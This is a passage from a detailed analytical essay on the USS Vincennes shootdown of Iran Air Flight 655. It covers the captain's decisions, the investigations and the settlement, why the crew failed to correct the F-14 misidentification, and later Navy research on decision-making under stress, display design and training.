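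Even if the aircraft was a fighter, it might not have meant to attack. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been on 2 February, so no confirmed attack had followed any of the 125 challenges in June and early July. If Rogers was 92 percent sure that he faced a fighter, and one in four fighters flying toward a ship during a battle meant to attack it, the chance of an attack would be only 23 percent. The one in four is a guess too, and a confirmed dive would justify a higher figure. But a crew that treats "F-14" and "attack" as the same thing can easily forget to consider whether a fighter means to attack.

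This arithmetic does not set the level of risk at which a captain should fire. If he compared the 37 deaths on the Stark with the 290 on Flight 655, he would need to be almost 90 percent sure of an attack before firing would save more lives than it took on average. That threshold depends heavily on whose deaths count under the rules. Rogers could not have known how many people were on the plane, and his orders were to protect his ship and crew, not to balance their lives against those of strangers.

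### The charge that he created the danger

Rogers's critics have focused less on his last four minutes than on the hours and weeks before them. Commander David Carlson of the Sides criticized the Vincennes in a letter in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, which the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He wrote that the ship's actions had been "consistently aggressive" for a month and had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser". He guessed that its crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do.

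Evans, in a study for the U.S. Naval Institute, traces the nickname to 2 June, the second day of the ship's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had legally stopped a cargo ship to search it, and the Vincennes had moved in close. Rogers ordered the Sides to move behind the frigate. Captain Robert Hattan, who was about to hand command of the Sides to Carlson, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters took the Sides out of Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. In *Storm Center*, Rogers dated the incident to 14 June and described himself as cautious. He later agreed the date was wrong.

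According to Cox, Rogers moved the ship 50 miles from its assigned station toward the Strait of Hormuz on the morning of 3 July, and the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move. Rogers turned back toward the strait at full speed when his helicopter's crew reported that they were under fire. The pilot had orders to stay at least four miles from the boats, but admitted under oath that he had gone within two or three miles of them. Carlson thought the boats might only have been firing warning shots, and Cox considers that probable.

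Evans combined Fogarty's report, the ship's data and later testimony to reconstruct what happened next, in Greenwich time:

1. At 06:39 Rogers asked permission to fire on boats that he described as closing on the American ships.
2. At about 06:40 the Vincennes and the Montgomery crossed into Iranian territorial waters.
3. At 06:41 Rogers received permission.
4. At 06:42 the boats turned toward the Vincennes.
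5. At 06:43 the Vincennes opened fire.

Crowe gave the fourth time to the House Armed Services Committee in July 1992. If he remembered it correctly, Rogers had asked for permission to fire three minutes before the boats turned toward him. Evans thought the Americans had been chasing boats that were heading for safety. A Navy camera team on the bridge filmed the ship passing one Iranian boat that lay still and another whose crew were relaxing on deck. Carlson wondered why Rogers had asked at all, since a captain facing a real threat did not need permission to defend his ship. Rogers said he had been trained to ask.

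Fogarty's report describes a more dangerous encounter. According to the report, two groups of boats approached to about four miles soon after 06:18 and kept closing after the first shot. The Montgomery's lookouts reported small-arms fire, and Rogers said bullets or shrapnel had hit his ship's bow. Evans watched the Navy's film and saw the Iranian shots land hundreds of yards short, 45 seconds after the Vincennes had opened fire. He saw only shallow dents on the hull, with the paint unbroken. The film does not cover the whole encounter, but it makes the boats look less threatening than Rogers described.

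The crossing into Iranian waters was embarrassing because the government had denied it. Crowe at first told reporters that the ship had been in international waters, and the Vincennes said the same in its radio warnings to the airliner. Fogarty's report records the crossing in one sentence, which the Pentagon left out of the version it released in 1988. Cox writes that the ship broke standing orders and that Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission to fire. In 1992 Rogers still insisted that he had never entered Iranian waters, although he also called the dispute "a problem of semantics".

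In its July 1992 cover story, "Sea of Lies", Newsweek accused the Navy of a cover-up and said that Rogers had been eager for combat, had started the fight and had followed the boats into Iranian waters. Crowe told the House committee that the evidence was slim and the charges of a cover-up "patently false". He accepted that the ship had entered Iranian waters, but argued that it had a right of innocent passage, which lets ships travel peacefully through another country's coastal waters.

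Evans replied that a ship chasing gunboats was not peacefully passing through. Rogers had a better defense under the rules of engagement, which allowed a ship that had come under attack to follow its attackers into their own waters as long as the attackers remained an imminent threat. The shots at the helicopter could count as the attack, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. It is harder to establish that the boats were still a threat, especially if they did not turn toward the ships until 06:42.

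Vice President George Bush told the United Nations on 14 July 1988 that the Vincennes had come to the aid of an innocent merchant ship in distress. The boats had been questioning merchant ships by radio that morning, and the Montgomery had heard explosions. But according to Fogarty's own findings, no merchant ship asked for help.

The critics' case weakens Crowe's list of problems that the captain could not control, because Rogers had considerable control over the battle with the boats. That battle was the main reason a plane from Bandar Abbas looked like an attacker, and it took up attention he might have given to the aircraft. Evans pointed out that Rogers had been racing toward the fight for half an hour and could have slowed down to gain time to understand the situation. Cox reports that some naval officers, including captains of nearby ships, thought Rogers had got into "a jam of his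 own making".

The evidence about Rogers's character is weaker than the evidence about the ship's movements. Hattan and headquarters both objected to what he did on 2 June, which makes Carlson's account of that day more credible. Evans also quotes an officer who remembered Rogers breaking the rules of engagement in training exercises, but Evans does not name the officer, who wrote to Carlson more than a year after the shootdown. Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles does not fit the idea that he was looking for a reason to shoot. His aggressiveness can explain why his crew reported a climbing plane as descending only insofar as it put them in a battle where they expected an attack.

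Rogers's choice at ten miles may have been defensible even if he should not have been in that position. Fogarty mostly judged the choice in his investigation. He accepted the decision to fight the boats as correct and did not examine whether a cruiser sent to defend against Silkworm missiles should have been chasing them. In 1992 a congressman asked Crowe whether he found any fault with Rogers, and Crowe answered that he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". Evans noted that military law can hold a commander responsible for much less than a crime.

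### The international inquiry and the settlement

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization reported on the shootdown in December 1988. It used navigation data from American naval officers to place the Vincennes well inside Iranian waters, as the U.S. Naval Institute study notes. The ship's position was therefore public more than three years before Crowe discussed it in Congress.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, arguing that it had broken international agreements protecting civil aviation. Iran also challenged the council of the UN's civil aviation agency for not finding the United States at fault. Iranian officials have called the shootdown deliberate, but nothing in the ship's recordings supports that, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers and his key officers believed they were firing at a hostile aircraft.

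The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane* notes that the United States never officially acknowledged wrongdoing. No international court has decided whether the captain was justified in firing.

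## Why nobody stopped the error

Between 06:47 and 06:54, at least eight people on three ships could have corrected what Captain Rogers believed about Flight 655. Most of them consulted a timetable, queried the aircraft again, noticed its climb or insisted on a warning, but nobody withdrew the F-14 label.

### The timetable and the second IFF query

According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the identification supervisor made the first check when the aircraft appeared, by looking at the airline schedule on his console. The regional command had first sent airline times to its ships on 28 June, five days earlier, and its briefing for arriving ships had not covered particular routes or flights. The message listed Flight 655 for 09:50 local time on Sundays and Tuesdays, and 3 July was a Sunday.

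The supervisor therefore had the right entry in front of him, but the flight was late. A timetable is good evidence that an airliner is due, but a mismatched departure time does little to rule one out, because flights run late. It would have been useful to ask whether that Sunday's flight had already left, but Fogarty's timeline does not record anyone doing so.

The crew might also have recognized the flight from experience. The Vincennes had patrolled near the Strait of Hormuz from 1 to 8 June and from 12 to 16 June. If the timetable was the same then, the ship had been in the area for four of the flight's scheduled departures, two on Sundays and two on Tuesdays.

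The tactical information coordinator made the second check by querying the aircraft himself after the supervisor announced the Mode II code. He got only a Mode III reply, which should have made him less sure. But Iranian warplanes also used Mode III, so he could treat the reply as consistent with an F-14. In the same minute he radioed other ships to report an F-14, although he had failed to confirm the code behind that identification.

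A missing Mode II reply is also evidence about an aircraft's identity. Suppose an F-14 that had just answered in Mode II would fail to answer the next interrogation one time in five, while an airliner would never answer in that mode. A missing reply would then multiply the odds of an airliner over an F-14 by five, enough to cancel a first report that had favored an F-14 five to one.

Aegis automatically queried the aircraft about seven times before the launch and never received a matching Mode II reply either. The officer who coordinated the combat systems testified that he had never seen the code. But operators will probably report a military code more readily than the absence of one, especially on a busy circuit.

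### The anti-air warfare coordinator

The anti-air warfare coordinator's job was to compare the operators' reports and catch mistakes before they reached the captain. He sat with the operators and had the airliner selected on his console from its first minute. He ordered the radio warnings and asked for permission to illuminate the aircraft with radar, but there is no record that he questioned the F-14 identification or the reported descent.

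One reason was this officer's inexperience. Captain Rogers had certified all his officers as qualified for their posts, but this officer had not finished the Navy's formal qualification for his. The officer also spent much of the last minute struggling with his console. He said he had seen the Mode II code himself, so he probably saw no reason to challenge the man who reported it.

The captain's reorganization had also weakened the position. Crist wrote that it "in effect denied a double check" on information from air alley. He thought the captain could not reasonably have foreseen this, since the arrangement had worked in training.

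The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, then began deciding which reports the captain needed to hear, while also making the most important ones himself. He could speak to the command row directly, so his reports reached the senior officers without anyone in between having to agree with them.

### The adviser's read-out

The air-warfare adviser was the last person who could check a report before it reached the captain. Crist was harder on him than on anyone else. He thought the adviser had accepted the word of "one or two second class petty officers" and told the captain as fact that the aircraft was diving, when the increasingly frantic tone of the reports should have put him on guard.

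The adviser explained that he had relied on people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. Such trust is normally useful, because a team is very slow if everyone rechecks everyone else's work. But the operators had earned their good record in training and on earlier patrols. None of the crew had been in combat before, so that record was weaker evidence of how they would perform that morning.

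Crist also wrote that a quick look at the read-out in front of the adviser "would have immediately shown increasing not decreasing altitude". This is slightly overstated, because the read-out did not show whether the plane was climbing or descending. But if the adviser had the right track hooked, the read-out would have shown about 12,370 feet at 06:54:00. If someone had just told him that the plane was at 10,000 feet and falling, one look at that number could have exposed the error.

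Analysts could not recover data from the adviser's console, so it isn't certain that he had the right track hooked at that moment. He probably did at 06:51, when the officer keeping the event log noticed the aircraft rising through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. If that officer was reading the adviser's screen, the adviser had evidence of a climb in front of him more than two minutes before he reported a dive.

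The adviser also spoke for the ship by radio, and he described the aircraft to headquarters as an approaching F-14 at 06:50 and again at 06:51. After reporting this twice, he may have found it harder to doubt the identification.

Crist's criticism led to the censure that Carlucci later withdrew. The U.S. Department of Defense release shows that Crowe recommended withdrawing it. He did not think the adviser's conduct was culpable. He also noted that a non-punitive letter was supposed to be a private lesson that did not affect an officer's career, and he thought the publicity had made that impossible.

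### A raised hand

The officer keeping the event log came closest to stopping the error. He called out "possible COMAIR" to the captain and the adviser, and the captain raised a hand in response. This happened at least two minutes before the captain turned the key.

The officer could tell from the captain's raised hand that he had been heard, but not whether the captain agreed or would act. The timeline does not record the officer repeating the warning or giving his reason, which was the rising altitude. Without the reason, the captain had little to weigh against an identification that seemed to rest on a military code. "Possible" also sounded weaker than the flat statements that the aircraft was an F-14, although it more accurately described what anyone knew.

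The officer's job that morning was to record events, and he had no formal role in identifying aircraft. The report describes no rule that required the captain or the adviser to answer an objection, or that required anyone to remove the F-14 label while the objection was investigated. Crowe later recommended that the ship formalize how it designated targets when airliners were nearby.

The firing sequence did include a formal check. After the captain turned the key, the missile system supervisor asked the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm the order to engage, and the coordinator did so. This guarded against launching a missile on a misheard order, but it did not verify the aircraft's identity.

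### The captain and the regional commander

Rogers practiced "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander overrules them. This frees a captain to concentrate on the greatest danger, which Rogers thought was the boats. Fogarty called them the "wolf closest to the sled". But a captain can overrule a mistake only if he notices it, and Rogers relied on the same subordinates to tell him what was happening in the air.

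Rogers testified that his confidence in one of his officers, evidently the adviser, "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact, a threat". He was treating his trust in the officer as further evidence about the plane. The adviser had based his own opinion on his trust in the operators, so neither he nor Rogers had added any observation to the operators' own.

A man sitting near Captain Rogers was reading out correct altitudes in warnings on the civilian distress frequency. Rogers had placed him at the first large screen, the adviser at the second and himself at the third. The man gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,000 feet at 06:51 and 10,000 feet at 06:52, so anyone who listened to both warnings could have worked out that it was climbing. But he was speaking to a pilot by radio, and Rogers and the adviser had no reason to treat his words as a report to them.

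Rear Admiral Less, in Bahrain, had no usable live feed of the ship's tracks. He had shown he was willing to question the Vincennes crew's reports at 06:39, when he asked them to verify that the Iranian boats were not leaving before he let them open fire, but he relied on the same crew for the answer.

When the Vincennes reported an F-14 twelve minutes later, Less told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Fogarty praised this as good judgment. A warning could save an airliner if the pilot heard it and turned away, but the crew could not use it to identify a plane that didn't answer. Less's staff had airline schedules in the operations office but had not plotted them in the room where he was following the battle. Fogarty accepted that Less had no time to verify the ship's information, and attributed Less's agreement partly to his confidence in Rogers and Aegis.

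Less could also have asked the Sides, whose tactical action officer was listening to the same radio net. The timeline does not show that he did, and nobody aboard the Sides volunteered an answer.

### What the Sides knew

One operator on the Sides challenged the airliner after hearing about it by radio. He read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code of 6707, and decided it was a "HAJ" flight, the American crews' name for the regular Iran Air service from Bandar Abbas. He had the code slightly wrong but identified the flight correctly. A second man remembered the same evaluation and said the two of them had reported it to their tactical action officer.

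An unofficial list of airliners' IFF codes may have helped people aboard the Sides recognize the aircraft as commercial. The regional command had given its ships no official list, so crews passed their own from ship to ship. The investigators' exhibits include one from the weapons control officer's console on the Sides. An observer who looked at that officer's IFF display remembered a code in the "6700 block", as well as growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

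The tactical action officer did not recall hearing the report. If his memory was right, the correct identification did not reach even the senior officers of the ship where it was made. The observer's account suggests the report was hard to miss, but he did not say who was shouting or whether the tactical action officer was listening.

Commander Carlson, the captain of the Sides, reached his own judgment. According to Fogarty's timeline, he considered the aircraft harmless for four reasons:

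- It would not pass close enough to the Sides to threaten her.
- The F-14 had little ability to attack ships.
- Nobody had detected radar signals from the aircraft.
- Earlier flights gave him no reason to expect an attack.

These reasons did not show that the plane was an airliner. The first concerned only his own ship, and the second would have reassured him even if the plane was an F-14. The course that took the aircraft past the Sides was bringing it much closer to the Vincennes. Carlson could have decided he was safe without realizing that the captain of the Vincennes was about to make a terrible mistake.

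According to Cox, Carlson ordered his missile radar pointed at the aircraft to provoke a reaction, got none, saw that it was still climbing and concluded that it was a civilian airliner. Cox says Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. Fogarty's published timeline does not mention that assumption, so the explanation depends on Cox's account. It is plausible because Less had similar confidence in Aegis.

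Carlson would have been right to think that the Vincennes had the better radar, and that radar was tracking the plane's altitude correctly. But he could not tell from that whether the crew had understood the data. The F-14 report he heard was a person's interpretation, and his own operators were in a good position to question it.

The surface commander had just placed the Sides under the tactical control of the Vincennes, so to object, Carlson would have had to contradict the officer now directing his ship. He also had little time, and after deciding the aircraft was harmless, he turned his attention to the Iranian P-3.

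At 06:48 the Sides reported over the data link that it had weapons trained on the aircraft, and about 40 seconds before the launch it warned the aircraft on the civilian distress frequency. Both were reasonable precautions against an unknown plane, but they could have suggested to the crew of the Vincennes that a second ship also considered the plane dangerous. The timeline records no message from the Sides calling it an airliner.

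### When several reports are really one

Crowe wrote that it was "not clear" whether the three watchstanders who supported the report of a descent had reached that view independently. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if all four people had read a descent from a console, but it would have added nothing if the three were only repeating the first report.

The odds used to analyze the captain's decision can show the difference. Suppose that an operator is five times as likely to report a descent if the aircraft is hostile as he is if it is an airliner. His report multiplies the odds that it is hostile by five. A second report multiplies them by five again if the second operator has read his own console and his mistakes are unrelated to the first man's:

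5 × 5 = 25

If the second man simply repeats what he has heard, he will report a descent whatever the aircraft is. His report is equally likely in both cases, so it multiplies the odds by one:

5 × 1 = 5

The day's departures from Bandar Abbas suggested odds of six to one in favor of an airliner. The captain would have heard four reports of a hostile aircraft whether all four were independent or three merely repeated the first. If each independent report multiplied the odds of a hostile aircraft by five, four would multiply them by 625 and raise the probability to 99 percent. One report repeated three times would multiply the odds only by five, giving a probability of 45 percent, so an airliner would still be slightly more likely.

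Most real reports fall somewhere between these extremes, because people look at their displays while also listening to each other. Suppose an operator who checks for himself would report a descent for 50 percent of hostile aircraft and 10 percent of airliners. If there is a probability *r* that he just repeats the first man's report, his own report multiplies the odds by:

(*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)) / (*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*))

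The table starts from the same odds of six to one in favor of an airliner.

| How often the second man repeats the first | Effect of the second report on the odds | Effect of both reports | Chance that the aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | × 5 | × 25 | 81% |
| One time in ten | × 2.9 | × 14.5 | 71% |
| Half the time | × 1.4 | × 6.8 | 53% |
| Always | × 1 | × 5 | 45% |

Even occasional copying can make a second man's agreement much weaker evidence that a report is true. If he copies the first man's report one time in ten, his chance of supporting a false report rises from 10 percent to 19, while his chance of supporting a true one rises only from 50 percent to 55. These percentages are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever careful observers rarely make a particular mistake and people who copy them always repeat it.

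Operators can also make related mistakes without hearing each other. Everyone who looked at the large screen display after 06:50 could see the same "F-14" label, and the whole crew had received the same warnings about Iranian fighters. If the label and the warnings led two men to misread their consoles, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

At 06:51 the tactical information coordinator told the aircraft carrier Forrestal that track 4131 was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. The carrier was probably looking at the Vincennes's own information, though its reply could have sounded like support. The Forrestal's radar plane never detected the airliner with its own equipment, and the plane had joined the data link on which the Vincennes was reporting the track.

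The adviser considered the aircraft a threat partly because staff in the ship's signals-intelligence room had not contradicted the F-14 report. He may have mistakenly attributed a report to them, then taken their failure to correct it as further evidence.

The overloaded voice circuits made it easier to mistake repetition for evidence. The tactical information coordinator spoke in every gap, while the officer who suspected an airliner apparently said so once, aloud, to two busy people. A listener who judged by how often he heard each view would have thought the evidence for an F-14 was overwhelming.

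Dotterway argued in her thesis that the ship lacked negative feedback, meaning a signal that pushes a system back toward its proper state. A thermostat provides it by turning off the heating when a room gets too warm. Her argument doesn't depend on her weaker theory that the consoles mixed up two aircraft. The crew could have used the altitudes on the read-outs to correct the error only if someone had been responsible for comparing them with the spoken reports.

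### How much checking was possible

The crew took some of the evidence against an attack seriously. Rogers held fire for more than a minute after the aircraft reached 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He could easily have dismissed the lack of a radar signal, since he knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off.

The check for radar signals may have worked better than the others because it used separate equipment, watched by a supervisor, and didn't rely on the operators who were reporting an F-14. Captain Rogers's restraint gave the crew an extra minute, but they did not use it to reconsider the identification. By Crowe's timing, the false reports of a descent began during that minute and gave Rogers another reason to fire.

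Crowe defended the captain and his senior officers for relying on their team. He wrote that it was "impossible in the heat of battle to double check every piece of data", and that a watch team trains and works as a unit. This is a fair response to the objection that a captain should verify everything. Rogers was directing a gun battle with one of his two guns jammed. If he had stopped to read altitudes, he might have missed a real attack from the boats.

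This defense is weaker for the adviser, whose main job was to assess the aircraft. Crowe wanted the adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm reports that changed the situation just before firing. A crew handles hundreds of reports in a battle but very few of that kind, and comparing two altitudes takes a few seconds. Crowe put the first false report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, which would have left enough time for the comparison.

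The tactical information coordinator recalled first reporting a descent at about the moment the captain turned the firing key. If he remembered the timing correctly, someone would have had to check the altitude and stop the engagement in the 17 seconds before the first missile left its launcher. In that case, the crew needed to check during the preceding three or four minutes, when they could still have asked why only one IFF reply had indicated an F-14.

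## Later experiments on expectation, displays and training

Fogarty's investigators had no recording of the Vincennes crew's conversations. In the 1990s the Navy put other officers through simulations of the same situation and recorded their voices and screens. Researchers could then watch trained people make mistakes like the crew's, and test displays and training that might prevent them.

### The Navy's research program

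The Navy called the program Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, traced it to the Stark, whose officers had judged an approaching jet harmless, and the Vincennes, whose officers had judged an airliner a threat. The researchers therefore had to help captains act sooner against real attackers as well as hold fire on harmless aircraft. Only making crews slower to suspect an attack might have prevented another mistaken shootdown but left ships more vulnerable to attacks like the one on the Stark.

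The later research started from the idea that stress had contributed to the shootdown. Five psychologists from the American Psychological Association had told Congress that the causes included "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress compounded by complex technology". Joan Johnston, a Navy psychologist who worked on the research program, explained in The Human Behavior Podcast episode *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston* that "stress" here included information overload and intense time pressure, so the term could apply to a crew that was not frightened.

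The project was under way by 1992 and lasted about seven years, ending with a book, *Making decisions under stress*. Dotterway disagreed with its starting point in her 1992 thesis, warning that the Navy could spend its resources on an "apparent" problem instead of the real one, which she took to be the lack of negative feedback.

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) described the simulator and the first trials in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Six linked computers stood in for consoles in an Aegis combat information center. The scenarios took place in the Persian Gulf, where friendly countries might suddenly change sides and friends, neutrals and enemies all used similar Western equipment. One or more aircraft approached the ship or a vessel it was protecting and did not answer warnings.

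The aircraft eventually flew away, as many had done in real encounters. Because this outcome could not prove a decision right or wrong, the researchers graded how the officers reached their decisions. This method suited a study of judgment, but it could not show how often a crew would have shot down an airliner.

### Mistakes in the simulator

Hutchins and Kowalski reported ten trial sessions, each with three scenarios. Expert observers counted 148 errors. The largest group, 33, involved losing the tactical picture. In 21 cases the team did not act on a message, and in six it did not verify a reported track.

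In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number, in both reports and orders, when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile. Trained people can evidently mix up two track numbers even when the computers are working correctly. This makes Cox's account of the discarded track number more plausible, though it does not resolve the difficulty over timing.

Hutchins and colleagues later measured how well experienced officers performed with the displays then in use. Six pairs of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer each worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts of interest and many others in the background. The researchers counted an error only if it might cause deaths or serious political embarrassment.

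The officers made an average of 14 such errors, apparently in each scenario, with a range from 9 to 22. They carried out only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Three Navy experts ranked the results by number of errors, and their rankings agreed closely.

Most of the errors were failures to act. Officers let aircraft come within weapons range without taking defensive measures, or left out required warnings. Some misread data and made a contact seem safer than it was, for example by reporting that it was turning away when it was still approaching. Officers also made the opposite mistake of wrongly warning an aircraft, often while it was still in its own country's airspace. These warnings made up 29 percent of the errors the researchers classed as losing awareness of the situation.

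Only 3 percent of the errors in that class, two cases, involved wrongly engaging an aircraft. Both targets were Mirage F-1 fighters. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers had skipped required steps, such as identifying or warning the aircraft, not necessarily because they should have held fire.

If overload alone produces errors in both directions, it does not easily explain why nearly all the errors in the Vincennes's written account made the airliner look more dangerous. Expectation would explain that better. But the officers in the simulator presumably knew what had happened to Flight 655, and some may have hesitated for that reason. They might have made different errors in 1987, just after the attack on the Stark.

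*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the closest match to the altitude error. Officers in the earlier tests sometimes confused whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and whether it was approaching or moving away. Morrison and colleagues attributed this to the limits of short-term memory. Experienced officers can therefore make this error in a simulator, without the danger of combat. But the paper does not report how often it happened, or whether officers mistook climbs for descents more often than the reverse. If they mistook climbs for descents much more often, that would be evidence of expectation, while an even split would suggest ordinary forgetting.

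Officers in the same tests also made errors that look more like the effect of expectation. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. Others judged an aircraft from old intelligence or from their view of similar aircraft. The crew of the Vincennes similarly held on to the F-14 label. The simulator results therefore support explanations based on memory and on expectation, and the two could easily have operated together.

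Relying on expectation is also a normal part of skilled work. Morrison and colleagues cited an analysis by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of how officers in combat information centers assessed situations. In 87 percent of cases, the officers compared what they saw with situations they had met before, and in 12 percent they built a new story to explain the evidence. They chose familiar tactics 94 percent of the time.

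These percentages describe how officers think, not how often they are right. Matching is fast, and it works well when the important features of a situation point to one familiar type, but altitude often doesn't. According to Hutchins and colleagues, crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a potential threat, but altitudes in between are hard to judge. Flight 655 passed 10,000 feet about two minutes before the first missile hit it. By then the crew could learn little from its altitude alone, and whether it was climbing or descending mattered more.

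### Whether the order of reports changes a judgment

Experiments with crews of the Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defense missile, came closer to testing expectation. For *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995), Adelman and Bresnick gave Patriot officers the same information in different orders on simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order changed both how the officers identified an aircraft and whether they engaged it.

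Order should not matter if people weigh each piece of evidence consistently. Suppose a military code makes a fighter five times as likely relative to an airliner, and a steady climb makes it one-fifth as likely. If the odds start out even, they end up even again whichever report comes first:

5 × 1/5 = 1/5 × 5 = 1

Now suppose that an operator discounts whatever disagrees with the first report. If he hears the code first, he may decide that a fighter could be climbing before an attack, so he lets the climb reduce the odds only to four-fifths of what they were. If he sees the climb first, he may decide that the code is probably a stray signal and let it raise the odds by only a quarter:

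- Code first: 5 × 0.8 = 4, or an 80 percent chance of a fighter.
- Climb first: 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, or a 20 percent chance.

The numbers are invented, but two people who discounted evidence in this way could reach opposite conclusions from identical facts.

Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a summary of this research, reports that the latest evidence has the greater influence on an operator unless he can explain it away, in which case his first impression prevails. Adelman found that experienced people explained away evidence both alone and in teams of two, so a second person did not reliably prevent it.

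The crew of the Vincennes received the supposed F-14 code early and could explain away the Mode III replies and lack of radar signals that followed. A climb was harder, though not impossible, to reconcile with an attack.

The Patriot results therefore help explain why the crew kept the F-14 label, but they do less to explain why it reported a descent that wasn't happening. The Patriot officers drew different conclusions from the same data, whereas the crew of the Vincennes got the data wrong. An officer who behaved as Adelman described could have reported a climbing F-14 and still wanted to shoot it down.

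The effect appeared only under certain conditions, so the evidence does not show that trained operators always believe what they hear first.

Adelman and Bresnick planned to test whether a different display could remove the bias. The armed services were still working on related problems much later. Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) worked with Army specialists on a trainer for the thinking skills of Patriot crews. In 2025, Livingston, Decker and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory were studying how to bring out such biases in military decisions (*Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*), which experimenters must be able to do reliably before they can test a remedy.

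### A display that showed the climb

Hutchins and colleagues thought the Vincennes crew had missed the airliner's climb partly because their consoles kept no visible history of its altitude. The TADMUS researchers designed a prototype screen that did. By 1996 it included:

- an arrow in the character read-out showing whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending;
- a side view of the aircraft's past altitude and distance, which replayed whenever an officer selected it;
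- a list of evidence for and against the current assessment, with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it;
- a chart of the actions required against the aircraft, showing which ones the ship had already taken.

An officer who wanted to call the airliner an F-14 would have seen the climb in the first two. The third could have revealed the assumption that the Mode II code came from this aircraft.

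The designers changed their minds about how much the computer should decide. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski wanted it to hide every contact that could not be a threat. Morrison and colleagues later held that it should not filter the data and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Leaving the data unfiltered is safer when the computer might misjudge an aircraft, but it gives the officers more to sort through on the screen.

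Eight experienced teams tested an earlier version of the prototype. Each team completed two scenarios with the new screen beside its usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. The researchers varied the order to balance the effect of practice.

| What the researchers compared | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
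| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |

Morrison and colleagues found a drop in spoken exchanges of sensor data, with a *t* value of 2.16 and 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired comparisons. Dividing 2.16 by the square root of 16 gives 0.54, so the average drop was about half as large as the typical variation between pairs, which statisticians would usually call a moderate effect. On an overloaded circuit like the one on the Vincennes, even a moderate reduction in talk could make the remaining reports easier to hear.

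The officers also tended to refer to aircraft more precisely when they had the prototype. Their teams questioned ambiguous orders, such as those with a wrong track number, somewhat more often, though this difference was not significant. Such a question might have exposed a mistake about track 4474.

The improvement in defensive action is harder to apply to Flight 655. Teams acted sooner against real threats, which would have helped the Stark, but the test did not directly measure whether they were less likely to fire on a harmless aircraft. The officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid shooting at friends and neutrals, and they rated the prototype's overall usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, though people can like a display that does not improve their decisions.

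The researchers also did not test each part of the screen separately, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the altitude arrow would reduce false reports of a descent. The main argument for the arrow is that an officer would no longer have to remember the previous altitude. But it would help only an officer who looked at the screen, and the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes had relied on what people told him.

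It is uncertain how much of this reached Aegis ships. Carlucci promised modified displays in August 1988. Eight years later, Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to infer whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Hutchins and colleagues likewise wrote that users of current systems had to remember earlier data and compare it with the latest figures.

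These two statements come from largely the same researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other. They also do not show whether the Navy had by then added plain altitude figures to the large screen or made the IFF range gate follow a selected aircraft, as Fogarty had asked. But a clear sign of climb or descent was evidently not yet standard in 1996.

### Training people to question and report

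TADMUS researchers also tried to change how officers used the equipment they had. One method used instruction, demonstration and practice to teach naval officers to examine their own explanation of an unfamiliar situation. It addressed the problem Adelman had found with Patriot crews. An officer can reasonably explain away one awkward fact, but he should begin to doubt his explanation if he has to explain away several.

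On the Vincennes, such an officer might have noticed that the F-14 identification depended on a code nobody could obtain again, a pilot who had kept his radar off and a fighter that kept climbing as it approached. Each was possible, but the identification should have looked weaker because it needed all three. The exercise takes time, though, so a crew with four minutes would probably have needed to start it when the second IFF query failed, not when the aircraft was ten miles away.

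Other training focused on communication, usually in teams of three or five. Saville and colleagues summarized a 1999 study by Entin and Serfaty of naval officers in a simulated air-defense mission. When the workload was high, the most effective teams adapted how they shared information better than the weaker ones did. This comparison alone cannot show that better communication caused the better performance, since good teams may be better at many things.

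Still, the finding fits what went wrong in air alley. If a petty officer had said "4131, 12,000 feet, climbing, 13 miles," listeners would have been unlikely to confuse the aircraft with another or to mistake its distance for its altitude.

The Navy also wanted to bring the training aboard ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, attributed this partly to smaller budgets, smaller crews and more time overseas. However, the gains from the prototype display and Entin and Serfaty's findings both came from simulators rather than ships at sea. Mistaken shootdowns are so rare that the Navy could not easily have detected even a large improvement by comparing their number before and after a change in training.

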